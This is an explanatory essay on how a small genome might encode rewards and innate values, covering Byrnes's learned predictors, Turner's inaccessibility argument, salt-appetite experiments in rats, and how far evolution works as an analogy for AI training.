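The genomes in these simulations are tiny largely because the experimenters gave the prey sensors that detect predators and other prey separately. A single number in the genome is therefore enough to make prey fear predators. A real animal must first distinguish predators from other objects, such as rocks.

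### The case for compact rewards

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the research organization Convergent Research, suspects that evolution put much of its information into rewards. He argued this in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. AI systems usually train on a mathematically simple objective, such as predicting the next word of a text. Marblestone thinks the brain has many specialized objectives, which apply to different areas and switch on at different ages.

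His account relies on a distinction from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and learns almost everything during life, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and produces innate reactions and rewards. The Learning Subsystem would take little genetic information to encode because its structure repeats. Marblestone points out that a program for an eight-layer network is hardly longer than one for a three-layer network.

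Patel suggested that this could explain how such a small genome builds an intelligent animal. A reward function can be a single line of computer code, and a thousand such lines take up little space. Marblestone agreed. At 50 characters per line and 8 bits per character, a thousand lines take up 50 kilobytes, less than one percent of the earlier guess of 7.5 megabytes for the part of the human genome that concerns neural wiring.

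But a line of code is short only because it can refer to things defined elsewhere. "If there is a spider on my skin, subtract one" is a short rule, but nearly all the difficulty is in detecting the spider, just as an innate fear of foxes depends on recognizing a fox by sight. Marblestone acknowledges this problem. The Steering Subsystem has its own simple senses, including a visual area called the superior colliculus that can detect threats, and he expects its wiring to take up much of the relevant DNA. Patel asked how many nucleotides the wiring would take, and Marblestone didn't know. Without that number, we cannot tell whether rewards take less DNA to encode than innate behaviors.

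Marblestone's main evidence comes from cell atlases, which sort brain cells into types by the genes they use. He says the Steering Subsystem contains far more types of neuron than the cortex, perhaps thousands. Innate circuits would need this variety so that neurons could connect to the right partners without learning.

The Allen Institute's 2023 atlas of the whole mouse brain, which has more than 5,000 clusters of cells, supports the general pattern. The lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus, has more types of neuron than the upper part, which includes the cortex. However, the types in the lower part are more closely related to one another, so many of them may be variations on a common design.

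A large number of cell types is evidence of detailed innate wiring, but not specifically of rewards. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, body temperature, hormones and many reflexes. In Marblestone's own example, a circuit makes a person flinch from a skittering insect, and he suggests that flinching also counts as a negative reward. An atlas cannot separate these functions, so researchers would have to activate particular cell types and see whether animals learn new actions to turn them on or off.

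The wiring of so many types may not be compact either. With 5,000 types, a table of the probability of a connection from each type to every type, at 8 bits per entry, would fill 25 megabytes, more than three times the 7.5 megabytes guessed for all neural wiring. The genome could use far less, because most pairs of types probably never come into contact and many types may share rules. But then the savings would come from the shared rules, which could make innate behaviors compact too.

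Evolution may also encode parts of learning other than rewards. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that species start by learning from reward alone, which is slow because a reward contains little information. A mutation then lets some other signal influence learning. If the mutation helps, selection keeps it, and over many generations the species comes to rely less on explicit rewards. On this view, a species first finds out through rewards which behaviors are worth learning, and evolution gradually builds in better ways to learn them.

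### Short rewards and complicated values

Even if human rewards have a short description, the values that people learn from them may not. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on GreaterWrong, argues that these values are nonetheless fairly simple. According to the post, evolution could adjust human motivation only because motivation acts through a few narrow channels. If so, an AI system that tried to learn human values by watching people would have only a few quantities to estimate.

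The post supports this with a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of k features, such as speed or distance from obstacles. The number of demonstrations is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where ε is the tolerated loss in performance, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the demonstrator looks. The post uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives approximately these numbers:

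| How far ahead the demonstrator looks | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

Reducing the number of features from 1,000 to 10 cuts the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of nearly 200. The post concludes that it might be possible to learn low-dimensional values but would be hopeless to learn complex ones.

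The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, but fewer might also be enough, so the 21 billion figure doesn't prove that learning complex values is hopeless. The formula also assumes the learner can already measure every feature. If one of the ten features is "fairness", the formula counts the demonstrations needed to learn how much fairness matters, but not whatever is needed to learn what fairness is.

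One commenter on the post raised a similar problem, noting that a few directions in a language model's internal activity seem to control whether it behaves well or badly across many topics, which might mean morality is simple. Another replied that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction works only because the rest of the model already contains the concept.

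The first commenter largely accepted this and suggested the size of the whole model as an upper limit. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit in 8 gigabytes. But that is more than ten times the size of the human genome, so it does not show that a genome could hold our values.

The second commenter also argued that the length of a reward function does not limit the complexity of the values learned from it, because experience contributes too. In terms of description length,

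values ≤ reward + learning method + experience

apart from a small constant. A lifetime of experience contains far more information than a genome, so this limit leaves room for very complicated values even when the reward is short. Singh and colleagues' boxes are a small example. The reward function was the same in every environment, but agents learned to value different squares depending on where the boxes were.

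A short, genetically encoded reward function limits how much people's values can vary for genetic reasons, but not how complicated each person's values can be. If many people had identical experiences and differed only in b bits of their reward functions, they could develop at most 2ᵇ different sets of values (ignoring chance).

Values might still be fairly simple because of how learning works. The same commenter pointed out that any effective learning method has to favor simple solutions, since there are otherwise too many possibilities to search. This would apply to the brain even if the genome had unlimited space, so simple values would not be evidence of a genomic bottleneck.

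### Compressing the reward itself

No experiment seems to have generated a reward circuit from a compressed genome and then measured which goals the agents acquire. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed networks that choose actions. Kanagawa and Doya used small genomes, but they wrote the reward formula by hand and left only a few weights to evolve.

Researchers could fill this gap by using a g-network to generate Ackley and Littman's evaluation network, while the action network starts with random weights. The evaluation network should receive raw images, so that it has to recognize food and predators. After the agents have learned, the researchers could move the food or reverse the controls and see what the agents pursue. They could then repeat the experiment with genomes of different sizes.

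Compression might do more damage to a reward than to a behavior. Suppose a compressed network misclassifies one pebble in 20 as food. If it controls pecking directly, the animal pecks at a few pebbles and loses a little time. If it supplies the reward, the animal can learn to look for those pebbles, especially if they are easier to find than food. A reward circuit that is right 95 percent of the time could therefore produce an animal that spends most of its life collecting pebbles, so accuracy alone would not be enough to judge the compression.

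## Whether a genome can refer to concepts learned after birth

A pebble and a seed look different, so a genome could in principle specify a detector to distinguish them. Concepts such as death and friendship have no particular appearance. People learn them during their lives, and the location of the neurons that come to represent them is not known in advance. If a fear of death or a wish for friends is partly innate, inherited circuitry must somehow connect to a concept that the person had not yet learned when the circuitry formed.

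A genome cannot specify in advance which neuron will represent a learned concept, because that depends on what happens during learning and differs from person to person. The address of one neuron among 10¹¹ takes up only 37 bits, but even an unlimited genome could not contain the right 37 bits. Artificial networks have the same problem. If a layer of 100 hidden neurons is trained twice from different random weights, a certain feature might end up in neuron 17 the first time and neuron 63 the second. An inherited connection to neuron 17 would reach the feature in about one network out of 100.

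### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), argued that inherited circuits cannot refer directly to such concepts. Turner, an AI safety researcher, reasons roughly as follows:

1. People learn the concept of death. It becomes part of their world model, the brain's learned picture of what exists and what leads to what. The world model is probably in the cortex, whose connections probably start out random.
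2. The location and form of a learned concept are therefore unpredictable. Even the general area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. An inherited circuit can take its input only from neurons at predictable addresses, such as the ganglion cells that carry signals out of the retina.
4. No inherited circuit can therefore fire when, and only when, a person is thinking about death.

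Turner accepts that a genome could connect a detector for cute faces to the retina and have it trigger a reward. A genome also shapes every adult concept indirectly, because it specifies how the brain learns. But Turner thinks the obstacle rules out inherited detectors for thoughts about one's family, for someone else's higher status and for sunk costs (money or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered). If so, the values and biases that involve these concepts must come from simpler inherited machinery combined with learning.

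The argument began as a comparison with AI. Someone who wants to build an AI system that values trees cannot write a program, before training, that will later read the number of trees from the system's internal activity. Turner concludes that at least one of three statements must be true:

- Programmers can overcome this obstacle, and the human genome already has.
- The genome overcame it in a way that programmers cannot copy.
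- The genome cannot directly refer to the vast majority of interesting human thoughts and concepts.

Turner defends the third statement and says that either the first or the third, if true, would be enormous news for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The statements can also be true together, since a genome might refer to a few concepts by a method that programmers could copy, and to no others.

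The third statement is less surprising than it sounds, because many apparently innate values may not need a connection of their own. A person who enjoys food and loves their children can work out that death would end both. One participant in the discussion of Turner's post added that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, which would be odd if an innate aversion attached to the concept once they learned it.

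### People blind from birth

Concepts may be easier to locate than the second step assumes. Different brains might form similar concepts in similar relative positions, with edge detectors in one area, shape detectors in the next and a concept of a person somewhere beyond them. One reader suggested that a genome could use this regularity. The genome contains good information about where simple sensations such as heat on the elbow will register, and if the distances between concepts are also predictable, those sensations could serve as reference points for locating the rest.

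Turner replies that people blind from birth use large parts of the cortex very differently, so their concept of a person should be in a different place. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss it. If that circuit were an important cause of caring about others, blind people would care less, but they do not. Turner concludes that the circuit either matters little or does not exist.

The reply depends on how much the concept's location varies. In 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and others asked people who had been blind from birth to feel 3D-printed models of faces and other objects during brain scans. A patch of cortex in about the same place as sighted people's face area responded most strongly to the faces. This makes rough locations look more predictable than Turner assumed, but a face area is not a concept of a person, and the finding does not show that a genome could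 locate an individual concept within such an area.

Turner also says that the first step, a random cortex, is sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary. A cortex could start with a good deal of structure, and its learned concepts could still end up in unpredictable places.

In the post, Turner at first gave less than a 4 percent chance that evolution had produced some other kind of circuit for detecting thoughts about people. After a conversation with Richard Ngo, Turner gave about an 8 percent chance to the broader possibility that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. Turner lowered this to 3 percent in August 2022, partly because of the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's criticism of theories of instinct. Lehrman had pointed to evidence that a chick's pecking, supposedly innate, develops from movements it makes inside the egg.

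In October 2024 Turner raised the estimate to 30 percent because of gradient routing, a training method that controls which parts of a network learn from which examples, so that an ability ends up in a known place. Turner claimed only that brains might do this. A tenfold increase after one new method suggests that the earlier figures mostly reflected the difficulty of thinking of a mechanism, and that difficulty is only weak evidence that none exists.

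### Goals set in bodily variables

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, objects to the third step. In a comment on Turner's post, he argued that evolution had more than the senses to work with when large brains appeared. Organisms without neurons already found food and avoided danger. Their regulatory systems computed quantities such as the need for energy, and a newer brain could receive the results through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state.

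Kulveit describes the mechanism in an interview with Filan (2024), *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. It relies on active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either change the prediction or act to make it come true. Most predictions can change, but on Kulveit's account evolution has fixed a few. If body temperature falls, the brain cannot learn to expect a colder body, so the error persists until the person acts to warm up.

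The learned world model then supplies the details. For example, a person learns that they usually wear a sweater outside when it is about 10 degrees Celsius. This expectation starts to work as a goal because it leads them to predict that they will pick up a sweater on the way out, even though no gene refers to sweaters. Kulveit says DNA has too few bits to specify a career, but probably has enough to make an animal seek food and mates, protect its body and perhaps, in social species, seek status.

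Filan asked why people differ so much if they all have the same fixed goals. Kulveit attributed most of the variation to differences in experience. For example, a child who grows up in an unstable place learns different expectations about risk. Culture also gives people more things to want.

A later review of Turner's post made the same objection and added that much of the linking between learned concepts and signals from the body happens automatically. The cortex learns partly by predicting these signals, so it links them to any concept that helps predict them. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the older fear reactions. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that this process gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

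Kulveit's account works best for needs that the body already measures. Low blood sugar is a reliable sign of hunger whatever a person believes about food. Love for one's family is harder to explain, as one reply in the thread pointed out, because no chemical in the blood measures whether relatives are doing well. An older system could release a hormone during contact with family members, but it would first have to recognize them.

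### Crude detectors and imprinting

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks recognition can begin with a very crude detector. He agrees that an inherited circuit has no fixed location for a learned concept, but argues that it can find the concept by detecting activity that resembles its own. He calls this correlation-guided proxy matching. Steven Byrnes quotes the proposal in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* and considers it very much on the right track.

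Cannell's model case is imprinting. A newly hatched chick has an innate circuit that responds to something like a large, nearby object that keeps moving. In normal conditions, this object is nearly always a parent. The learning part of the brain also forms a much more detailed representation of the parent. Because the innate circuit and the learned representation are active at the same times, the circuit can connect to the representation, which then takes over. After the critical period for imprinting, the chick follows its own parent and not other large moving things.

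The innate detector can be crude and still identify the right learned feature. Suppose the brain has a million learned features, each active half the time and unrelated to the others, and the detector agrees with the right one in 80 percent of cases. Over 100 separate moments, the right feature will agree with the detector about 80 times. An unrelated feature has less than a one in 200 million chance of agreeing at least that often, so the chance that any of the million will is below 1 percent.

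Real features are related, however. "Parent", "large bird" and "thing that brings food" are active together much of the time, and the matching cannot separate them unless they occur separately in the chick's early life. Imprinting fails this way, so a chick that sees a human during the critical period can follow the human. Cannell regards such errors as evidence for his account, and says the method is only reasonably reliable and needs a fairly normal early environment.

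Cannell extends the theory to human motives. Simple detectors for human shapes and symmetry could find the learned concept of an attractive person, which would explain why pictures can also arouse people. A circuit that suppresses attraction to childhood companions would normally prevent incest, but fail between siblings who grew up apart. Jealousy would take two stages. Attraction would first pick out a particular person, and cues such as gaze, smiling and touch would then pick out the thought that this person desires someone else. The errors fit the theory well, but Cannell worked backward from known errors, so they support it less than new predictions would.

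There is some direct evidence that imprinting has two parts. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that chicks with damage to one region of the forebrain could not learn to prefer a particular object but still developed a preference for a stuffed hen over an artificial object. The inherited and learned preferences therefore depend on different circuits. The experiments do not show whether the inherited circuit normally locates the learned one in the way Cannell describes.

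Another participant in the discussion distinguished two ways a crude detector might work. It could locate a learned concept that the animal's decisions then refer to, or it could just trigger a reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning would produce whatever concepts help obtain it. Researchers could try to tell these apart by silencing the innate detector after the critical period. A chick should keep following its parent if its motivation had transferred to the learned concept, but gradually stop if it depended on continuing rewards.

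Another reply in the thread argued that imprinting never faced Turner's obstacle, because the senses can detect a large moving object. For a concept like being cheated, it is hard to name a simple signal that would identify the right thought. A further commenter suggested that a few rough examples might be enough. For death, these could be serious illness, loss of consciousness and the sudden inability of other creatures to act, and the right concept would be the one that best fits them all. Turner answered that each of these examples is itself a fairly abstract concept, and gave schemes of this kind a 4 to 8 percent chance of explaining a significant share of human mental events.

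### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in an earlier interview that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes has essentially solved this problem. In Byrnes's theory, the learning part of the brain trains predictors of innate reactions, and these predictors come to respond to the relevant concepts as they learn.

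In Marblestone's example, an insect moves toward a person. The simple senses of the Steering Subsystem, the innate part of the brain, detect something small, dark and fast approaching the body, and the person flinches. A particular group of neurons is active during the flinch, and its location is predictable because the group is innate. Another group, perhaps in the amygdala, receives input from the whole world model and learns to predict whether a flinch is about to happen. Each flinch provides a training signal for what this second group should have predicted a moment earlier.

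A standard error-correcting rule is enough to show how this singles out a concept. The prediction p is the sum of the weights of all active concepts. After each event, the weight of every active concept changes by

Δw = 0.5 × (r − p)

where r is 1 if the person flinched and 0 if not. Suppose a child has the concepts "spider" and "kitchen", with weights that start at zero, and sees spiders only in the kitchen.

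| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Weight of "spider" afterward | Weight of "kitchen" afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | 0 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen alone | 0.50 | No | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 0.75 | Yes | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Kitchen alone | 0.38 | No | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 0.81 | Yes | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Kitchen alone | 0.28 | No | 0.72 | 0.14 |

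The predictor at first gives the kitchen as much weight as the spider, but visits to the kitchen without a spider correct this. Then somebody in another room says there is a spider on the child's back. The word activates the concept, and the predictor's output jumps to 0.72 even though nothing is crawling. The output comes from a fixed location, so inherited wiring can carry it back to the Steering Subsystem and trigger fear.

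The genome specifies the reaction to predict, the learning rule and where to send the result, so it never has to specify which neurons represent spiders. The same rule could work for other reactions, such as laughing or tasting salt. A reward signal alone would teach less because, according to Marblestone, punishing the flinch teaches a person to avoid the situation that caused it, whereas a predictor of the flinch also responds to a book about spiders or a room known to contain them.

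Under the simple rule, the fear disappears too quickly. If the child keeps hearing the word without seeing an insect, the weight halves each time, from 0.72 to 0.36 to 0.18, but real fears often last much longer. One remedy is for "conversation" to acquire a negative weight, so that talk about spiders becomes less frightening but spiders themselves do not. Byrnes has elsewhere proposed another, in which the Steering Subsystem often treats the predictor's output as correct and overrules it only when sensory input gives a clear reason, so a false alarm need not count as an error.

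Every such predictor also needs an innate reaction to learn from. Marblestone describes feeling embarrassed at the thought that a famous scientist might hear him explain that scientist's theory badly on a podcast. Podcasts are too recent for evolution to have specified this reaction, so the embarrassment would have to begin with simple, innately recognized signs of status or friendliness, and nobody has a complete list of them. A fear of death is especially hard to learn this way, because nobody survives death to learn what preceded it. A predictor could learn what precedes pain, falling or suffocation, but a general fear of death would have to come from combining these predictions or from reasoning.

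Byrnes and Cannell disagree about whether people have an innate drive for status. Cannell thinks children learn to want status because other people's opinions determine what they are allowed to do. If so, no inherited circuit has to refer to status. Byrnes strongly believes there is also an innate drive, but he expects innate detectors to be very simple. His post describes evidence that the human superior colliculus has an inborn face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

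If Byrnes is right, Turner's fourth step is true in one sense but misleading, because the genome contains no connection to the concept of a spider yet reliably produces a brain in which one forms. Ngo similarly objected in the discussion of the post that what one person calls a roundabout method, another might call direct specification. A commenter proposed avoiding this dispute over wording by asking whether a gene could change how people think about seeking power without otherwise affecting behavior. Such a gene would show fine control over a single concept, however indirect the mechanism, but it would be very hard to prove that the gene did nothing else.

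Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and says it is hard to name the exact next experiment. Existing experiments bear on parts of it.

### Rats that had never needed salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a learned cue can become attractive without any new experience of what it predicts. A metal lever slid into the cage just before the rats received a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats disliked this and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats their first severe sodium shortage. When the lever next appeared, the rats eagerly approached, sniffed and nibbled it, though they had not tasted any salt since the shortage began.

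This is difficult to explain if the brain stores only a single value for each cue. Every earlier pairing had made the value of the lever more negative, and nothing had happened since to raise it. The result makes sense if the brain stores a prediction of salt and evaluates it afresh each time:

value of the lever = predicted salt × current value of salt

If the rat's prediction of salt from the lever is 0.9, and the value of salt is −1 in a healthy rat and +1 in a salt-deprived one, the lever's value changes from −0.9 to +0.9 as soon as the rat becomes deprived. The rat's genome can prepare it for a shortage it has never experienced, even though none of its ancestors ever saw a lever.

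Other experiments support both parts of the formula. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had tasted salt only when it was mixed with something bitter or sour. When they became short of sodium, they drank the bitter or sour liquid without any salt in it, although they had never tasted salt while deprived. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that sodium deprivation reversed the value of the salt taste itself. In healthy rats, a salty solution reduced licking and lowered the activity of dopamine neurons, which help to signal reward. In deprived rats, it caused vigorous licking and peaks of activity larger than those for sugar.

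A model that computes reward from the body's distance from its ideal state reproduces such effects, according to *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. The model fits Kulveit's idea of goals set in bodily variables, while the prediction of salt fits Byrnes's idea of learned predictors. The experiments do not favor either idea, because the rat seems to need both mechanisms.

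The salt results also do not contradict Turner's conclusion about abstract concepts. Salt has its own receptors on the tongue, which inherited wiring can reach directly, while an abstract concept such as friendship has none. The rat had only to learn that the lever comes before the taste. The results show that a want defined by a sensation can extend instantly to a learned object.

### Learning hands and gaze from motion

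Friendship and status probably depend on simpler social concepts, such as where another person is looking. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a computer model that learned to recognize hands and gaze direction from unlabeled natural videos. Both are difficult to recognize, because hands change shape constantly and often take up little of the image, and the cues to gaze are subtle. Yet infants begin to follow other people's gaze at three to six months, according to slides from CBMM, a research center based at MIT.

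The model had an innate detector for what Ullman and colleagues call "mover" events, in which a moving region of the image touches a stationary one and makes it move or change. In everyday scenes the moving region is usually a hand. The detector had no built-in description of fingers or skin, but it collected examples from which the model learned what hands look like and where they tend to appear relative to the rest of the body. The model could then find hands that were not moving anything, including in still pictures.

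The model next learned to estimate where people were looking. People usually look at an object when they reach for it, so at the start of each mover event the model recorded an image of the person's face and used the direction from the face to the point of contact as the correct gaze direction. After enough examples, it could estimate gaze in new images. The Weizmann Institute's *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* reports that the model's accuracy approached that of adults under similar conditions. The test used 700 images of eight people, and the model was always tested on a person it had not learned from. It relied mainly on the direction of the head, which is also what infants use first.

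This is good evidence that a crude innate signal can lead to a much more sophisticated concept, as Cannell's and Byrnes's proposals both require. It also shows how learning one concept could help a child learn another. A child who can follow gaze can find out what interests other people, which no motion detector could reveal directly.

However, the model had innate help beyond the motion cue. It started the gaze task with a working face detector, and the researchers chose in advance that it would learn the direction of contact. Its signal trained a new classifier whose output was already in a known place, so the model never had to search an existing world model for the right concept. This is closer to Byrnes's predictors than to Cannell's matching. The model could learn where someone was looking, but it could not come to care about it because it had no motives.

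### Why compressed networks avoid the problem

This problem did not arise for the g-network of Shuvaev and colleagues, because it generated the whole network for a fixed task. In the digit classifier, the output neuron for the digit 7 has the same label in every generation, and the genome sets all the weights that lead to it, so the categories exist before the network processes its first image. Training can improve the network afterward, but no inherited circuit has to locate a concept that training created. High innate accuracy is therefore not evidence that a compact genome could attach a motive to a concept learned later.

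Feng and colleagues' robots were a closer test of this problem because their inherited layers had to work with random ones. But if those layers passed on only a tendency to use small forces, they did not have to identify anything in particular.

A more direct experiment would use a g-network to generate only a small innate part, with crude senses and a few fixed reactions. The rest of the network would start from different random weights in each individual and learn about its surroundings. Researchers could let each individual learn that a symbol stands for some danger, then show it the symbol alone. A genome that specifies only fixed connections should produce the right reaction in a few individuals by chance, while one that specifies a predictor should produce it in most of them, wherever in the network the concept has formed.

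## Whether the bottleneck separates human value formation from gradient training

Evolution had to shape human motives without access to the neurons that would come to represent human concepts, whereas AI developers can change every weight of a network, even after it has learned its concepts. Some researchers therefore conclude that the way people acquired their values is a poor guide to the goals that training gives an AI system.

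They are responding to an analogy that AI safety researchers have used for years. Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an individual passes on through its own offspring and by helping relatives. Few people care about this number, and many use contraception. If selection for fitness produced minds that want other things, training an AI system toward a goal might also produce a system that wants other things.

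The objection based on the genomic bottleneck has four steps:

1. Evolution could change people only by changing a small genome.
2. A small genome could set only learning rules, rewards and rough wiring, so it could not install a goal such as genetic fitness.
3. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter that produces an AI system's behavior.
4. Human indifference to genetic fitness therefore says little about which goals AI training instills.

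### Learning that ends with each life

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) bases his criticism of the analogy on what happens to learning at death, rather than on the size of the genome. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI capabilities that would outpace safety methods, as human capabilities once outpaced evolution.

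Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution then updates the genome once, and everything the individual learned is lost except what culture preserves. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Pope thinks this explains the jump in human capabilities. To repeat it, a developer would have to build a learner whose own objective leaves out human values, let it do billions of times more learning than the outer process, and never intervene, which is not how anyone trains AI systems.

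The same structure changes what we can infer from human indifference to fitness. People learn throughout their lives, so Pope regards an ancient forager and a modern city dweller as two separate training runs on different data, whereas the usual analogy treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* uses the example of ice cream. Our ancestors had none, so evolution could not penalize a taste for it, but developers can penalize unwanted behavior when they see it.

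This version of the objection depends on the transmission limit, not the storage limit. A genome a thousand times larger would still be updated only once per generation and would still receive nothing the individual learned. Experiments that vary genome size therefore provide little evidence for or against it.

AI training has since come to resemble Pope's picture of evolution slightly more. Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, and the reward may depend only on the answer. However, gradient descent calculates the weight changes from the reasoning itself, and the next attempt starts from the trained network. In evolution, there is no record of what an individual thought, and each newborn has to start learning from the beginning.

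Pope and another AI researcher, Nora Belrose, later used the bottleneck as grounds for optimism. They argued that human reward circuits must be simple enough for a genome to encode, yet these circuits reliably give people empathy for friends and parental instincts. They concluded that gradient descent, which can change a network more precisely, should be able to instill values at least as reliably. The argument shows that crude rewards can have consistent effects, but not that those effects will match a designer's intentions. Human reward circuits also reliably produce a desire for revenge, and nobody specified in advance which values they should produce.

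### A genome as source code

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of learned predictors explains how a genome might reach the concept of a spider, questioned which process in biology corresponds to AI training. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) compares training with an individual's lifetime. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities.)

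| Human | AI system |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that trains and runs the network |
| Learning during life | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

Evolution does not appear in the table because engineers fill its role by writing the code, and Byrnes expects them to keep doing so. Automated search is good at producing complicated programs that take little computation to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles but take enormous amounts of computation to test.

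This mapping weakens the contrast between a small genome and a large set of weights. The code for training a network is also tiny compared with the network itself, so both processes start from a short program. The developers' main advantage is that they also choose the training data. A genome has some influence over experience too. In the discussion of *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, one participant suggested that an instinct to attend to faces might fill a child's experience with social information. But a genome cannot assemble a trillion words of text or add examples when learning goes wrong.

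Someone who accepts this mapping and rejects the evolution analogy can still expect AI systems to acquire the wrong goals. Human rewards do not make people care about fitness, and a reward that engineers write may likewise fail to give a network the goals they intended. Byrnes's 2021 post predicts difficult alignment problems whether or not engineers design the learning algorithm. His *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes alignment as much harder than most researchers who work on language models believe, though not as intractable as Yudkowsky thinks.

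### What a small genome can install

The claim that a small genome can set only learning rules, rewards and rough wiring is false for artificial networks, if taken literally. The most direct evidence comes from compressed-genome experiments, in which Shuvaev and colleagues' genomes produced networks that did well at reading digits and playing BeamRider before any training of their own. Deer mice inherit a style of burrowing, which shows that real genomes can also specify more than rough wiring.

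The experiments provide less evidence about what the human genome could do, because they used narrow tasks, compression ratios far below the cortex's, and an algorithm that copied learned weights back into the genome. They therefore don't contradict a weaker version of the argument, which claims only that the human genome is too small to specify most of what an adult knows and wants.

But genome size may not be why people lack a goal of genetic fitness. Stating that goal would take few bits in a brain that already had the concept of a gene. Our ancestors had no such concept, and more DNA would not have given it to them. Turner's argument suggests that even if they had known about genes, a larger genome could not have located the concept in their brains.

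Having fitness itself as a goal may also have offered little evolutionary advantage. Singh and colleagues' worm-eating agents did far better when rewarded mostly for novelty than when rewarded only for fitness, and a larger genome would not have changed that.

None of the compressed genomes specified a reward, so those experiments bear on the first two steps of the argument, about what a small genome can hold, but not on the inference from those steps to conclusions about AI goals. They also don't show whether gradient descent gains much from being able to adjust every parameter.

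### Bits per generation, per episode and per token

The number of adjustable parameters limits how much information training can store in a network, and training stores less than that if the training signal carries less. For example, if a single yes-or-no answer determines how a billion weights move, there are only two possible results.

*Selection As Noisy Channel* estimates the signal in natural selection. Genes that help their carriers become more common, but chance also changes how common they are, especially in small populations. If selection is the signal and chance is the noise, information theory limits how much a population can gain per generation. Converted to bits, the limit is approximately

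½ log₂(1 + Nₑ × V)

where Nₑ is the effective size of the population and V is the variance in the logarithm of fitness. With a population of 10,000 and a V of 0.01, so that individuals typically differ from the average by about 10 percent, the limit is 3.3 bits.

Spreading a new mutation to the whole population requires −log₂ p₀ bits, where p₀ is its initial share of the gene copies. A mutation that starts as one copy among 20,000 requires 14.3 bits, so selection could establish at most about one new mutation every four generations. A more useful mutation spreads faster but requires the same number of bits. The real rate is probably much lower, because selection mostly removes harmful mutations. In 1957 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated one new mutation per 300 generations.

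These formulas leave out sex, which can combine useful mutations from different individuals. The physicist David MacKay calculated that sex could raise the gain per generation to roughly the square root of the number of relevant positions in the genome, or 10,000 bits for 100 million positions. His model assumes strong selection on genes with independent effects.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes a similar estimate for reinforcement learning. In the usual methods, which researchers call policy gradients, the model attempts a task and receives one reward at the end. The update to the weights is

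G = S × A

where S lists how to change each weight to make the attempt more likely, and A is a single number for how much better than average the attempt was. S has as many entries as the network has weights, but it depends only on the attempt. Only A carries information about what the developers reward. If A can take just a few values, each attempt supplies only a bit or so. A success-or-failure reward supplies at most one bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and nothing when it always fails.

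Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, provides a much richer signal. The model receives a correct answer for every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that typical text contains about one bit per token that the model cannot predict. This is the information needed to memorize the text, so it is an upper limit on what the model learns in general.

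| Process | Information per step | Steps | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection since humans and chimpanzees separated | 3.3 bits per generation | 300,000 | 10⁶ bits |
| Reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1 bit per attempt | 5.3 million | 5×10⁶ bits |
| Pretraining of GPT-4 | 1 bit per token | 10¹³ | 10¹³ bits |

The number of generations is approximate, and MacKay's figure would make the first total about 3,000 times larger. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a reasoning model from early 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and the number of tokens used here is an outside estimate. It comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which puts the model's size at about 10¹² parameters. Experiments suggest that networks can store about two bits per parameter, so a network of that size could hold about 2×10¹² bits, which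 is less than the training signal but more than 300 times the capacity of the human genome.

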